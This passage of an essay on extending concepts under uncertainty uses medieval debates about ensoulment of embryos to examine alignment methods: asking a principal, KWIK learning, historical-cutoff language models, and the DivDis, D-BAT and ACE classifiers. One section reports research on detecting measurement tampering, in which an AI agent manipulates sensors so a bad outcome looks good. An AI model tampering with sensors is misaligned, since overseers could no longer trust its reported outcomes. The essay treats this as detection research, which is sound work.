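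She adds that the Church had long relied on probable opinions where lives or basic rights were at stake, such as in deciding when war, capital punishment and killing in self-defence are permissible. Her other examples are slavery and the castration of boys to preserve their singing voices. These two support her claim about what the tradition allowed, but they also give reason to doubt probabilism.

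Someone could object that the law clearly forbids killing innocent human beings, and the only doubt is whether an embryo is one. Tauer answers with a case discussed by the theologian Richard McCormick, in which removing a fetus that is probably dead might save the mother. One authority on probabilism held that if the holder of a right may not exist, the right is also uncertain, and a sufficient reason can override it. Tauer thinks this applies even more clearly to an early embryo. But the same principle seems to allow the hunter to shoot if he has a good enough reason, since there may be no one in the bushes.

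A better reply, from Żuradzki, is that whether a decision under uncertainty is correct depends on the evidence at the time, not on whether anyone can check the answer later. If a fire destroyed the bushes before anyone could look, the hunter would still have been wrong to shoot. So being unable to check for a soul does not by itself make the risk more acceptable.

However, Żuradzki also points out that the hunter can never be completely certain, and that we normally let him shoot if the risk of killing a person is negligible. The tradition tolerated some risk as well. Tauer cites the Jesuit Thomas Wassmer, who wrote that moralists let a woman use a douche for up to ten hours after a rape, although conception might already have occurred. Tauer can therefore still rely on her claim that a soul is very unlikely to be present in the first two weeks or so, because early embryos can split or fuse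 and, on the traditional view, souls cannot. If she is right, she can argue for a permissive answer on days 1 and 5 without probabilism. That argument doesn't support permissive answers at day 60 or week 17.

### Penalties and conduct

Canon lawyers had a maxim that penal rules should be read leniently. For abortion, this means applying "ensouled" only when the soul had clearly arrived, so that nobody receives the penalty for homicide in a doubtful case. A person deciding whether to end a pregnancy has reason to be cautious in the other direction, and to treat the fetus as ensouled if it might be. Silvester Prieras combined the two kinds of caution when he advised confessors to hear the greater sin but punish the lesser.

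It is less clear that canon law as a whole worked this way. The Congregation acknowledged that medieval authors distinguished early abortions from later ones in judging the sin and setting penalties. According to Tauer, the law kept this distinction from Gratian's collection of about 1140 until 1869. But a lawyer who was certain that the early embryo had no soul would also have set a lighter penalty, because he thought the crime was less serious. The lighter penalties are therefore weak evidence of caution under uncertainty. Clement III's ruling about the priest and the belt is evidence to the contrary, since he resolved a doubt about homicide against the priest. However, the ban may have been meant more to protect the sacraments than to punish him.

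The Holy Office, the Congregation's predecessor, set yet another standard for baptism. Tauer reports that a 1713 decree required priests to baptize a fetus conditionally if there was a reasonable foundation for thinking that it had a rational soul, and forbade them to do so otherwise. A priest baptizing conditionally states that he intends the sacrament only if the recipient can receive it. A mistake therefore does little harm, yet the Holy Office still required some positive reason to believe that the soul was present. On Tauer's reading, the only support the Congregation offered in 1974 was that nobody could prove the soul's absence.

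## Asking the principal

A system that can't tell which criterion the medieval judges used could ask its principal. The principal's answers would decide between the criteria, so the system would not have to choose a vocabulary for measuring simplicity or a label to be cautious about. But it would still have to decide when to ask, whom to ask and how to put the question, and each decision can change the answer.

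### Answering only when every criterion agrees

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a method, usually called KWIK after the title, in which a learner may answer "I don't know". The learner then sees the correct answer, but it may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. A single wrong answer counts as a failure.

Their first example is a search for the cheapest route through a network of roads. Each road has three features, and its toll depends on an unknown price for each feature. A traveller who has paid 3 for a road with features (1, 1, 1) and 1 for a road with features (1, 0, 0) can work out that (0, 1, 1) costs 2, but not what (0, 0, 1) costs. A traveller who guessed that every feature costs 1 would match both tolls and could keep taking the same route forever, although a cheaper one exists. A KWIK learner detects that the tolls so far don't determine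 the third price, and tries the road that would reveal it.

With a short list of candidate rules, the learner can simply keep every rule that fits the answers so far. For a new case, it works out what each remaining rule implies. If the rules all agree, it gives their answer. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", receives the correct answer and deletes the rules that got the case wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one rule, so a learner that starts with five rules needs at most four.

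The learner may need all four answers if it can't choose the cases. Suppose the principal's criterion is the embryo's own power of development, and the cases arrive in the order week 17, day 60, day 16 and day 5. Each answer is yes, and each removes only one criterion. Before it has any answers, the learner can decide only the week 24 case.

### Three well-chosen questions

In active reward learning, the system chooses its own questions. The five criteria are nested, so it can search them much as people search a dictionary, by opening it near the middle:

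1. Ask whether the day-60 embryo has a soul. If the answer is no, only felt movement and the organs needed for thought remain, and a question about week 17 decides between them.
2. If the answer is yes, ask about day 16. A no leaves only organ form.
3. If that answer is also yes, ask about day 5. A yes means own power of development, and a no means settled individuality.

Two yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most four possibilities, so no plan can guarantee success with fewer than three questions. If the five criteria are equally likely, this plan needs 2.4 questions on average.

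The best question to ask also depends on what the system has to decide. The expected value of a question q is

V(q) = Σₐ P(a) · maxₓ E[U(x) | a] − maxₓ E[U(x)],

where a is a possible answer, x is an available action and U(x) is the value of that action. The formula compares the best the system can expect to do after hearing the answer with the best it can expect to do without asking. Take the scientist with the five-day-old embryo again, for whom using it is 10 units worse than leaving it alone if it has a soul and 1 unit better if it does not. If the criteria are equally likely, there is a one in five chance that it has a soul, so she should leave it alone unless she learns more.

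| Case in the question | Chance of a yes | Information about the criterion | Value for the decision about day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 or day 5 | 0.2 | 0.72 bits | 0.8 |
| Day 16 | 0.4 | 0.97 bits | 0.6 |
| Day 60 | 0.6 | 0.97 bits | 0.4 |
| Week 17, movement felt | 0.8 | 0.72 bits | 0.2 |
| Week 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Days 16 and 60 are equally good days to ask about first for someone who wants to learn the criterion. For the scientist, asking directly about day 5 is worth twice as much as asking about day 60.

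The system needs the values 10 and 1 before it can calculate any of this, so it must already have some information about what matters to the principal. Armstrong makes a similar point about when to ask, using the example of a robot about to move six centimetres to the right. Normally it should just move, but it matters a great deal if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. If the system has no information that people care about cats, it can't tell that this is the time to ask.

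### Principals without a settled criterion

The three-question plan assumes that the principal has one of the five criteria in mind and applies it consistently. The plan can appear to succeed even when these assumptions fail. Suppose the principal thinks that the soul arrives when the embryo implants in the womb, which happens in the second week. He would answer yes for day 60, yes for day 16 and no for day 5, and the system would conclude that his criterion was settled individuality. His answers fit that criterion in all six cases, but the two criteria give different answers for day 12, when the embryo has implanted but might still split into twins.

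Li and colleagues assume that the true rule is on the learner's list. The learner can discover that it isn't if the answers eliminate every candidate, but not if it stops asking once only one candidate remains. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, call this assumption a major limitation and study a version of the method that relaxes it.

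Learning from an inconsistent principal takes many questions. Li and colleagues show that a learner needs about (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses to estimate the chance that a biased coin lands heads to within ε, with probability 1 − δ. If a principal's yes or no about one embryo were like a coin toss, the system would need about 185 answers to estimate the chance of a yes to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. That estimate still wouldn't show whether the embryo meets his criterion.

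The principal may also say "I don't know". Augustine, who never settled when the soul arrives, might well have said this about every early embryo. KWIK has no procedure for this reply, because it assumes that somebody always supplies the right answer.

Armstrong distinguishes two reasons why a system might be uncertain about what people want. They may have a preference that they haven't expressed in enough detail, in which case asking them more questions will help. Or the preference may be undefined, so feedback won't be enough and the system has to resolve the ambiguity in some other way.

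Aquinas probably had some views of the first kind. He believed that a fetus could move before it had a rational soul, so he would almost certainly have rejected felt movement as the criterion, and asking him could have revealed this. His view of a zygote, or fertilized egg, is harder to determine. He might have answered at once that it has no organs and therefore no soul, and his readiness to apply his principle to Christ's body suggests that unusual cases didn't trouble him much. But he never had to decide whether the soul required organs or only that no outside agent was still shaping the embryo, because he believed that semen built the organs, so both conditions were met at about the same time. If someone had explained fertilization to him, he would no doubt have reached an answer, but he would have been making a new decision rather than reporting an existing view. His view on the choice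 between own power and organ form was therefore probably undefined.

If the theologian were available, we could test whether his view was settled by changing the wording and order of the questions. His answers should stay the same if it was settled, but might change if it was undefined. He would remember his earlier answers, though, so a proper test would need several identical copies of him, each asked one version of the questions.

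One alignment researcher suggested in reply to Armstrong that when an answer depends on the phrasing, the system should ask the principal how he would like to be asked. Aquinas, who usually set out objections before giving his own answer, might have asked to hear the strongest arguments on each side first. This would make a careless answer less likely, but somebody would still have to choose the arguments, and the question about how to ask would also have to be phrased.

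### Whom to ask, and what to tell them

Medieval people who agreed about every ordinary pregnancy might have given different answers about a zygote, because their work drew their attention to different features. Aquinas would have considered how the body was organized. Innocent III had to decide who could become a cleric, and could leave the meaning of "animated" to others. A physician could describe the limbs of a miscarried fetus. A judge needed a fact that a witness could swear to, and the pregnant woman was the only witness to quickening. A system would probably have learned to go by the form of the organs if it consulted the physician, and by felt movement if it consulted the judge. None of the twelve verdicts comes from a pregnant woman, although she had the most at stake.

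The date also matters. Popes changed the penalties for early abortion in 1588 and again in 1591, so a system that took each new ruling as a correction would have changed its answer twice in three years. The principal's knowledge of embryology would matter too. A theologian in 1880 could have known of Hertwig's discovery, which favours own power of development, but not of Driesch's in 1891, which is a reason to wait for settled individuality.

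Even the question about day 60 requires some modern biology. A confessor who followed Aristotle's figures would have said yes for a male embryo and no for a female one, and together those answers would eliminate all five criteria, so somebody would have to correct his beliefs about female embryos before asking.

On AXRP, Armstrong mentioned the option of idealizing human feedback in ways that people themselves would see as an idealization. An idealized Aquinas would presumably know all the relevant embryology, so the order of the discoveries would matter less. But someone would have to decide whether he should also know what the Church later taught. If he did, he might defer to it, and the system would learn nothing from his answer that it couldn't read in a modern Church document.

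### How the wording can supply the answer

If the system asks a well-informed principal whether a zygote has its own power of development, the principal will say yes. If it asks whether the zygote has organs, the same principal will say no. Both answers are correct, but neither establishes whether the zygote has a soul. A system that treats either as an answer about the soul has chosen the criterion itself, but its records will attribute the decision to the principal.

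Asking "Does it have a soul?" is fairer, but the principal needs to know what "it" is. The system could describe a speck smaller than a grain of sand, with no limbs, heart or head, or a living thing that will form all its own organs without further help from its father. Both descriptions are true of the same cell, but the first suggests the answer is no and the second suggests it is yes. A translator into medieval Latin would have to make similar choices. If he wrote that the embryo has "formative power", Aquinas, who used that term for what semen does, might wonder whether the embryo had taken over the father's work.

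Wording affects how language models answer questions, even those with a correct answer. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, had a modern model rewrite multiple-choice questions about everyday activities such as cooking and fishing in pre-1800 style. Another modern model, Qwen3-4B, answered 66% of the original questions correctly but only 54% of the rewritten ones. Their own model, trained on text from 1700 to 1913, scored 36% on the originals and 40% on the rewritten ones. The questions tested common sense rather than morality. A shift of this size would be harder to notice on moral questions because they have no agreed answer key.

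People's moral judgments can change during a conversation. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 people talked to a language model and predicted its moral opinions, in sessions that typically lasted 22 minutes. Half talked to a model trained on text from before 1931, and the rest to a modern one. Before and after the conversation, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 with the historical model, and from 5.54 to 5.39 with the modern one. The experiment compared models rather than wordings, so it doesn't measure framing, but it suggests that a principal who discusses a question at length with an AI system may end with a different opinion.

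### Language models trained only on old texts

A language model can be copied and reset, so it could be asked the same question in many wordings without its earlier answers affecting later ones. If a model's information were limited to what people knew in 1270, it might serve as a kind of theologian to consult. Several groups have trained models on text from before a cutoff date, but most of these models are English and have cutoffs centuries after 1270. Luo and colleagues tested five of these models on 1,744 historical events. The table shows how often each model could give correct information about an event beyond what the question contained.

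| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 billion | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The last column should be zero. The smallest figures in it aren't very reassuring, because those models could hardly recall anything from before their cutoffs either. TimeCapsuleLLM's texts end the year before Hertwig published his work on fertilization, so a more capable version would be an interesting model to tell about the discovery. Its answers would still reflect the views of nineteenth-century London, where its texts come from.

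Later knowledge gets into these models in several ways. Luo and colleagues traced an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a long-running series that a library had dated by its first volume. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that the model it describes knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues also used Claude, a modern model, to judge their model's replies during conversational training. They acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour anachronistically, and one earlier version replied in lists after the training.

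For a moral question, leaks of later values into a model's training data matter more than leaks of later events. Luo and colleagues warn that their model may have absorbed social values from after 1913, and that these would be difficult to detect. A mention of the United Nations shows that the training data included later texts, but a statement that an embryo deserves respect could come from a text of any century.

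Medieval texts would be harder to separate by date than Victorian books, which usually have a year on the title page. Liu (2026) had this problem with classical Chinese in *Lüshi-1840*. His first collection was supposed to end in 1840, but he had dated many of the books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. The writer Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, ended up in the sixth-century Liang dynasty because of his surname. Liu rebuilt the collection, and events after 1840 are clearly harder for the new model to predict than earlier ones. But when he searched the new collection for signs of later writing that his cleaning rules hadn't used, he found at least four late books and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of his tests on the model itself had revealed this material. Liu also mentions a much smaller Chinese model with a cutoff of 1424, only about a century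 and a half after Aquinas, but its maker later found an eighteenth-century editorial layer in 19% of its documents.

There may also be too little Latin. The collection in *LAMB* (McCarthy, 2026) has about 24 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and covers every period of the language, including modern web pages. Talkie was trained on 260 billion. McCarthy's model is an encoder, which analyses text and doesn't hold conversations, and it has no cutoff date. *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a study of medieval Latin documents, concludes that no reliable generator exists for Latin with spelling as unstable as theirs. Aquinas wrote eight and a half million words, an enormous amount for one person, but talkie's training text is more than ten thousand times as large.

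It would be easier to ask a modern model to answer as Aquinas. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tested this approach for the early twentieth century. A modern model given examples of period prose did not imitate it convincingly, and remarks that something was "not yet known" in 1914 spoiled some models' answers. Training a model further on a couple of hundred period passages worked better. But when experts had to pick the authentic passage out of four, they chose it 56% of the time and the retrained model's version 30% of the time. Modern models' training data also includes the later debates about Aquinas and embryos, so a model's answer about a zygote might come from Haldane and Lee, or from Donceel.

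Even a model with a perfect cutoff would represent only the texts that people wrote and preserved. Yakura and colleagues caution that talking to such a model does not establish what people of the period believed. A model trained on everything that survives from the thirteenth century could imitate a theologian or a church lawyer, because such men wrote a great deal, but it would have almost no record of what a pregnant woman thought when she first felt the child move.

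## Keeping every consistent extension

A system with nobody to ask can still avoid choosing one criterion by keeping every criterion that fits the medieval verdicts and reporting, for each new case, whether those criteria agree. Machine-learning researchers call the set of hypotheses that fit the data the version space. The learner that asked its principal about disputed cases also kept a version space, but only to shrink it.

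When hypotheses run from narrow to broad, a learner needs to store only the narrowest and the broadest. Among the nested ensoulment criteria, the narrowest is having the organs needed for thought, and the broadest is having its own power of development.

There is no such short list for neural networks, because a large network could fit the same labels in an enormous number of ways. A single trained network can't always be relied on to give uncertain predictions on the hard cases. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that the network may learn a spurious correlation, meaning an association that holds in the training data but not elsewhere, and then make confident but wrong predictions where the association fails.

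### Training classifiers to disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) makes the version space manageable by treating two classifiers as the same if they agree on a particular batch of unlabelled cases. On the six embryo cases, implantation in the womb and settled individuality count as one hypothesis. On a batch with only day-1 and day-5 embryos, four of the five criteria merge into one, and only own power of development remains separate.

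The DivDis method looks for classifiers that disagree on a batch of unlabelled examples. Suppose that every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could rely on the animal and another on the background, and both would label all these photographs correctly. DivDis trains a network with several outputs, called heads, to label the photographs correctly while giving different answers about unlabelled ones, such as cows in a desert. Labelling one desert cow then shows which head to use.

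Rewarding disagreement alone could produce a head that reverses the first head's answer on every new photograph but still relies only on the background. DivDis therefore minimizes the mutual information between the heads' answers, a measure of how much knowing one answer helps predict the other. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds in which every labelled waterbird was on water and every labelled landbird was on land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of classifiers.

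D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed at about the same time, trains its classifiers one after another. The second must fit the labelled data and contradict the first on the unlabelled data. If the two give probabilities p₁ and p₂ of a yes, the penalty for agreeing about a case is

−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂].

The reasoning is pessimistic. Nobody knows the new labels, so the second classifier represents the worst mistake that the first could be making.

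### How ACE works

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, argue that both methods assume too much about how often the right concepts disagree. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) starts with labelled cases from an old setting and unlabelled cases from a new one. Several human concepts C₁, …, C_F match every old label but disagree on some new cases. Because the labels don't determine which concept the trainer meant, ACE is meant to learn one classifier for each.

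The mix rate is the share of new cases on which the concepts do not all agree:

r = P(C₁(x), …, C_F(x) are not all equal), for a new case x.

The user of ACE supplies a lower bound for this rate, and the system trains on the sum of two losses:

L₁ = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(yᵢ | xᵢ, θⱼ)

L₂ = Σ over g of [λ(g)/k(g)] · Σ over i in T(g) of Σⱼ ℓ(cⱼ(g) | xᵢ, θⱼ)

Here ℓ(y | x, θⱼ) is minus the logarithm of the probability that classifier j gives to label y. L₁ therefore trains every classifier to fit the N old labels. In L₂, g is a pattern of disagreement, such as no from the first classifier and yes from the second, and cⱼ(g) is classifier j's answer in that pattern. T(g) is the set of k(g) new cases on which the classifiers' answers are already closest to that pattern. The lower bound determines k(g), and λ(g) is a weight.

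Suppose there are 100 unlabelled embryos and the bound is 0.1, divided equally between the two ways a pair of classifiers can disagree. For each pattern of disagreement, ACE picks the five embryos with the highest probability of showing it. If the first classifier gives an embryo a 30% chance of a yes and the second gives it 80%, the probability of no-then-yes is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If ACE picks this embryo, it adds −ln 0.7 − ln 0.8, or about 0.58, to the sum for that pattern. Training reduces this amount by lowering the first classifier's probability of a yes and raising the second's. The other ninety embryos add nothing to L₂, so it doesn't force the classifiers to disagree about them.

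This selectiveness is the main change from the earlier methods. D-BAT's penalty is zero for the true concepts only if they disagree about every new case, which means a mix rate of 1. The DivDis penalty is zero only if their answers are statistically independent, which means a mix rate of 0.5 when each concept applies to half the cases. ACE's loss is zero for the true concepts whenever the bound for each pattern is no higher than that pattern's real rate.

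### What the experiments found

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and text datasets, varying the mix rate from 0.1 to 1. DivDis had its best results at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as the theory predicts. ACE with a bound of 0.5 beat the others at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. With a bound of 0.1, it beat the others at a mix rate of 0.1 and got worse as the rate rose.

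They also used the original bird photographs, which include some labelled waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The methods received only bird labels, so they had to discover the background as a second concept.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, hardest combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
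| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |

ACE was slightly better than DivDis at recognizing birds and much better at recovering the background, which matters more to someone who wants to keep every concept.

Another experiment tested methods for detecting measurement tampering, in which an AI agent interferes with sensors so that a bad outcome looks good. "The outcome is good" and "all the sensors report a good outcome" agree in the trusted data but differ when the agent tampers. The researchers scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method, which looks for sensors that contradict one another, scored 0.985 on a task about guarding a diamond and 0.961 on a task about generated stories. ACE scored within 0.01 of that method on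 the first task. On the second, it scored lower than that method but clearly higher than the simple baselines.

ACE did this without using any sensor readings from the untrusted data. Daniels and colleagues suggest it could therefore help against an agent skilled enough to leave no contradictory readings. The language models in these tests had only 350 million and one billion parameters, so the result is an early sign at best.

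They state two limitations. First, ACE is sensitive to the bound. They propose raising it until the loss starts to climb, but they knew the test results when they set the threshold for "climbing". Second, the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant while still fitting the old labels. All the experiments used two classifiers, whereas the ensoulment table has five criteria.

### Why more hypotheses do not help much

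Training more classifiers to fill out an incomplete set did not improve scores on the hardest combination of bird and background when Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested DivDis and D-BAT in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data). Counting only the best classifier in each set, D-BAT scored 57.1% with both two and five classifiers. DivDis scored 49.4% with two and 48.4% with five, and it got worse with as many as 64.

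Other choices made far more difference. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data had the wrong mix rate for the method. Replacing the best pretrained network with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and no network was best on every dataset.

Benoit and colleagues also prove that a set can be very diverse and contain nothing useful. Suppose the right answers for two new cases are yes and yes. A set of the other three possible pairs of answers (yes–no, no–yes and no–no) is diverse, because any two of them agree on at most one case, but none of them is right about both cases. Diversity helps only if the learner already tends to find sensible hypotheses. For example, a medieval scholar could have written down twenty criteria by naming twenty organs without coming any closer to settled individuality.

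### Applying the rule to the six cases

The five criteria give the same result only for week 24, so the rule classifies the other five cases as contested and the mix rate is 5/6. In an ordinary pregnancy, the contested period runs from fertilization to about week 20. Its end is approximate because the table has no case between weeks 17 and 24.

In practice, the mix rate would vary widely between settings. A fertility clinic handles only early embryos, so its mix rate would be 1. In a ward for premature babies, it would be close to 0.

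The embryo cases would also be a problem for the training methods. DivDis has an optional penalty for heads that give every new case the same label, because its designers regard such heads as degenerate. The criterion of own power of development gives a yes in all six cases. If the designer expected half the labels to be yes, this criterion would receive a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69, while organ form, which divides the cases three and three, would receive none. A technical setting would thus count against ensoulment at conception without anyone having discussed embryos.

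ACE has a different difficulty. By default it divides its bound equally among all the patterns of disagreement. Five yes-or-no criteria have 2⁵ − 2 = 30 such patterns, but only four occur in the table, because the criteria are nested. Sensor tampering is similarly one-sided, since the agent has no reason to tamper when the outcome is good, and in that case Daniels and colleagues trained on the one pattern that could occur. Anyone using ACE on embryos would have to make the same adjustment, which requires knowing in advance that the criteria are nested.

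### Acting on the set

Listing the contested cases doesn't settle what to do with an embryo. On day 16, the criteria of own power and settled individuality imply that the embryo has a soul, and the other three imply that it does not. Suppose each criterion has a weight of 0.2, which gives 0.4 for a soul and 0.6 against. As before, using the embryo in research loses 10 units if it has a soul and gains 1 if it does not.

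| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Two yes, three no | No answer |
| Worst case, comparing possible losses | 10 if used, 1 if left alone | Leave it alone |
| Weighted vote | 0.4 against 0.6 | No soul, so use it |
| Weighted average of values | 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 1 = −3.4 | Leave it alone |

The vote ignores how bad each mistake would be. It also depends on how finely the criteria are divided. If someone added "runs on its own genes", which embryos do from about the third day, and "has implanted in the womb" to the list, four of seven equally weighted criteria would imply a soul on day 16, and the vote would reverse. The results under unanimity and the worst case would not change, because embryos meet both new criteria after the earliest criterion and before the latest.

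*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that anyone who plans for the worst case needs a good reason to expect this to work, and could include that reason in a weighted average instead. Here the reason is the 10-to-1 difference in harm, which the average already includes. The average would allow the research only if the weight given to a soul being present fell below 1/11, while the worst-case rule would forbid the research at any weight above zero.

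Armstrong prefers combinations with diminishing returns. On AXRP he suggested taking the logarithm of each possible set of values and adding the results. In his example, people have no fixed exchange rate between the Mona Lisa and human lives, but hardly any reasonable rate leads to a world without art or without people. If each further gain in one value counts for less, the best plan keeps some of both.

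This works for quantities. Suppose a laboratory has 100 day-16 embryos and uses n of them. The criteria that imply a soul value the 100 − n that it spares, and the others value the n that it uses. Adding the values without logarithms gives 0.4(100 − n) + 0.6n, which is highest when the laboratory uses all 100. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, discusses this effect: when possible goals exclude one another, maximizing their weighted sum amounts to pursuing the most probable one. With logarithms the sum is

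0.4 ln(100 − n) + 0.6 ln n,

which is highest at n = 60.

Multiplying either value by 10 leaves the answer at 60, because it only adds a constant to the logarithm. The rule therefore doesn't need a common scale between moral views, which Żuradzki thinks we lack, but the 10-to-1 difference in harm has no effect on the answer. Someone who believes that these embryos are persons would also be unlikely to regard 60 deaths as a compromise.

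For a single embryo, the method cannot rank the options, because each option gets a value of zero from some criteria and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Setting a small minimum value avoids this, but the decision then depends on the minimum chosen. If every criterion gives 1 to the act it favours and 0.01 to the other, using the embryo scores 0.4 ln 0.01 ≈ −1.84 and leaving it alone scores 0.6 ln 0.01 ≈ −2.76, so the result matches the vote. If the criteria that imply a soul instead give 0.0001 to using the embryo, that score falls to about −3.68 and the scientist should leave it alone.

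### Extensions that are exact opposites

Daniel Filan raised a more general objection on AXRP. Suppose an AI system has learned that he wants a high bank balance. One extension is that he always wants this. Another is that he wants it until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and wants a low balance from then on. Both fit everything he has done so far. After that point, nothing is good according to both, so a cautious combination of the two can't identify any outcome as good.

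Armstrong agreed that combining values does not really work when they are strictly opposed. A goal of making paperclips is easy to combine with human flourishing, since the world can have more of both, but a goal of causing extreme suffering is not. He replied that there should be signs before a real reversal. For example, Filan might have talked about cashing out on a certain date, or called Bitcoin evil. Without such signs, Armstrong would ignore the reversed extension, as we ignore "grue".

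Armstrong also thought that odd extensions would tend to cancel out, because for each one in which a person suddenly stops valuing something, there is another in which the person values it twice as much. Filan pointed out that the average of X and −X is zero, so a system that averaged a person's values with their opposites would value nothing. The cancelling works only if someone has already assigned low weights to reversals. Armstrong gave three reasons for doing so: reversals are more complex, other human values do not behave like this, and people would say no if asked whether they wanted their values to reverse. These are good reasons, but they come from knowledge of people and not from the set of extensions.

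When only the embryo is at stake, the ensoulment criteria are not opposed in this way, because leaving the embryo alone is acceptable under all five. A criterion that implies the embryo has no soul on day 16 removes only one objection to destroying it and doesn't make destroying it good.

This changes when the pregnant woman's interests count too. Suppose that on day 16 she needs a treatment that would end the pregnancy, that the treatment is worth 5 units to her, and that ending the pregnancy is 10 units worse if the embryo has a soul. Treatment is worth +5 under the three criteria that imply the embryo has no soul on day 16, and 5 − 10 = −5 under the two that imply it has one. These values are exact opposites, as in Filan's example. The average is +1 if the five criteria have equal weight, and 0 if the two groups do.

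The five criteria conflict only over that choice. A second treatment that helped her equally and spared the embryo would be best under all of them, because all are compatible with her health counting for 5 units and none makes the embryo's death valuable in itself. No option is best under both of Filan's extensions, because they conflict over the balance itself.

The ensoulment case also passes Armstrong's test for a reversal, which requires evidence of one. Antoninus's exception for saving the mother ended at ensoulment, so the historical record includes a change in the right decision at that moment. The criteria place ensoulment at different times, but the 5 units for the treatment do not come from any of them. A system that had learned only the concept of ensoulment could not supply that figure.

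### Criteria missing from the list

The main weakness of this rule is that it depends on its list of candidates. Benoit and colleagues point out that if the right criterion is missing, no later choice among the others can make up for it. A medieval list would probably have included organ form, felt movement and the organs needed for thought. It might have included the embryo's own power of development, since Aquinas considered whether the embryo could build itself before he rejected the idea. It would probably not have included settled individuality, because medieval writers knew about twins but had no evidence that one early embryo could become two.

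If the criterion of settled individuality is removed, five cases are still contested, so the system would report the same mix rate. But the remaining four criteria give identical answers for days 1, 5 and 16, so neither a vote nor any series of questions could lead the system to draw a line between day 5 and day 16.

If own power were also missing, the three remaining criteria would all imply that there is no soul on days 1, 5 and 16. The mix rate would fall from 5/6 to 1/3, and the system would report three of its most disputed cases as settled. A short list of criteria makes unanimity easy to achieve, even though unanimity looks like the safest rule for acting on a set.

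More medieval verdicts would not have solved the problem. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that even unlimited data may not identify the right feature if the training environments never vary the misleading ones in distinguishable ways. It also reports that a few varied environments can be more informative than many similar ones. One observation of an embryo dividing into twins would have been more useful than ten thousand more ordinary pregnancies.

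A modern system trained on images of such embryos might produce a classifier that starts to output yes at about day 16, but someone would still have to work out what it had learned. Lee and colleagues use heat maps to show which part of an image each head relies on, and these easily distinguish a cow from the grass. They would be less useful here because the embryo's loss of the ability to split is not located in any one part of the image.

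## Whether Aquinas's principle leads to conception

Philosophers have already extended the concept of ensoulment by hand. They kept Aquinas's principle that a rational soul needs a suitably organized body, replaced his embryology with modern embryology, and worked out when the soul would arrive. Their dates range from fertilization to about the twentieth week. If they had all reached the same date, ensoulment would be like energy, which had a single successor when physics changed.

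The first attempts relied on new errors in embryology. In 1620 Thomas Fienus, a professor of medicine at Louvain, argued that the rational soul arrives on the third day and shapes its own body. Donceel reports that observers of the period thought they had seen complete human bodies, with tiny brains, in embryos days or weeks old. Some concluded that the whole body exists in miniature in the egg or the sperm and just grows. Anyone who believed this could apply Aquinas's principle strictly and still hold that the soul arrives at conception, as Aquinas did for Christ, because the organs would be present from the start.

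Biologists later gave up the idea of a miniature body, but many Catholic writers kept the early date for ensoulment. In 1879, three years after Hertwig published his work on sea urchins, an anonymous theologian defended that date on other grounds. Haldane and Lee summarize him as arguing that if whatever forms the body is inside the embryo, the soul is present at once. Their own argument is a fuller version of his.

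### Two meanings of "suitably organized"

Haldane and Lee distinguish two requirements that the principle might impose. The first is that the body have actual organs, developed enough to support the activities typical of its species. The second is that it have only enough material organization to develop those organs. A fertilized human egg meets only the second. Haldane and Lee concede that Aquinas apparently required visible organs, but they think his principles support the second requirement once we correct his biology.

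Their main argument concerns what causes the body to develop. Aquinas held that a cause must be at least as perfect as its effect, and neither menstrual blood nor semen seemed capable of producing a human being. He therefore made the father the principal cause and the semen his instrument, just as a saw is a carpenter's instrument. A saw cuts only while someone is using it, so the active part of the semen had to stay in the womb until the body was ready.

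Modern embryologists find no outside agent directing the embryo, yet it goes on developing in a complicated, regular way for months. Haldane and Lee argue that the embryo must therefore direct its own development. They regard building a human body as a specifically human activity, so they conclude that the embryo already has a human soul.

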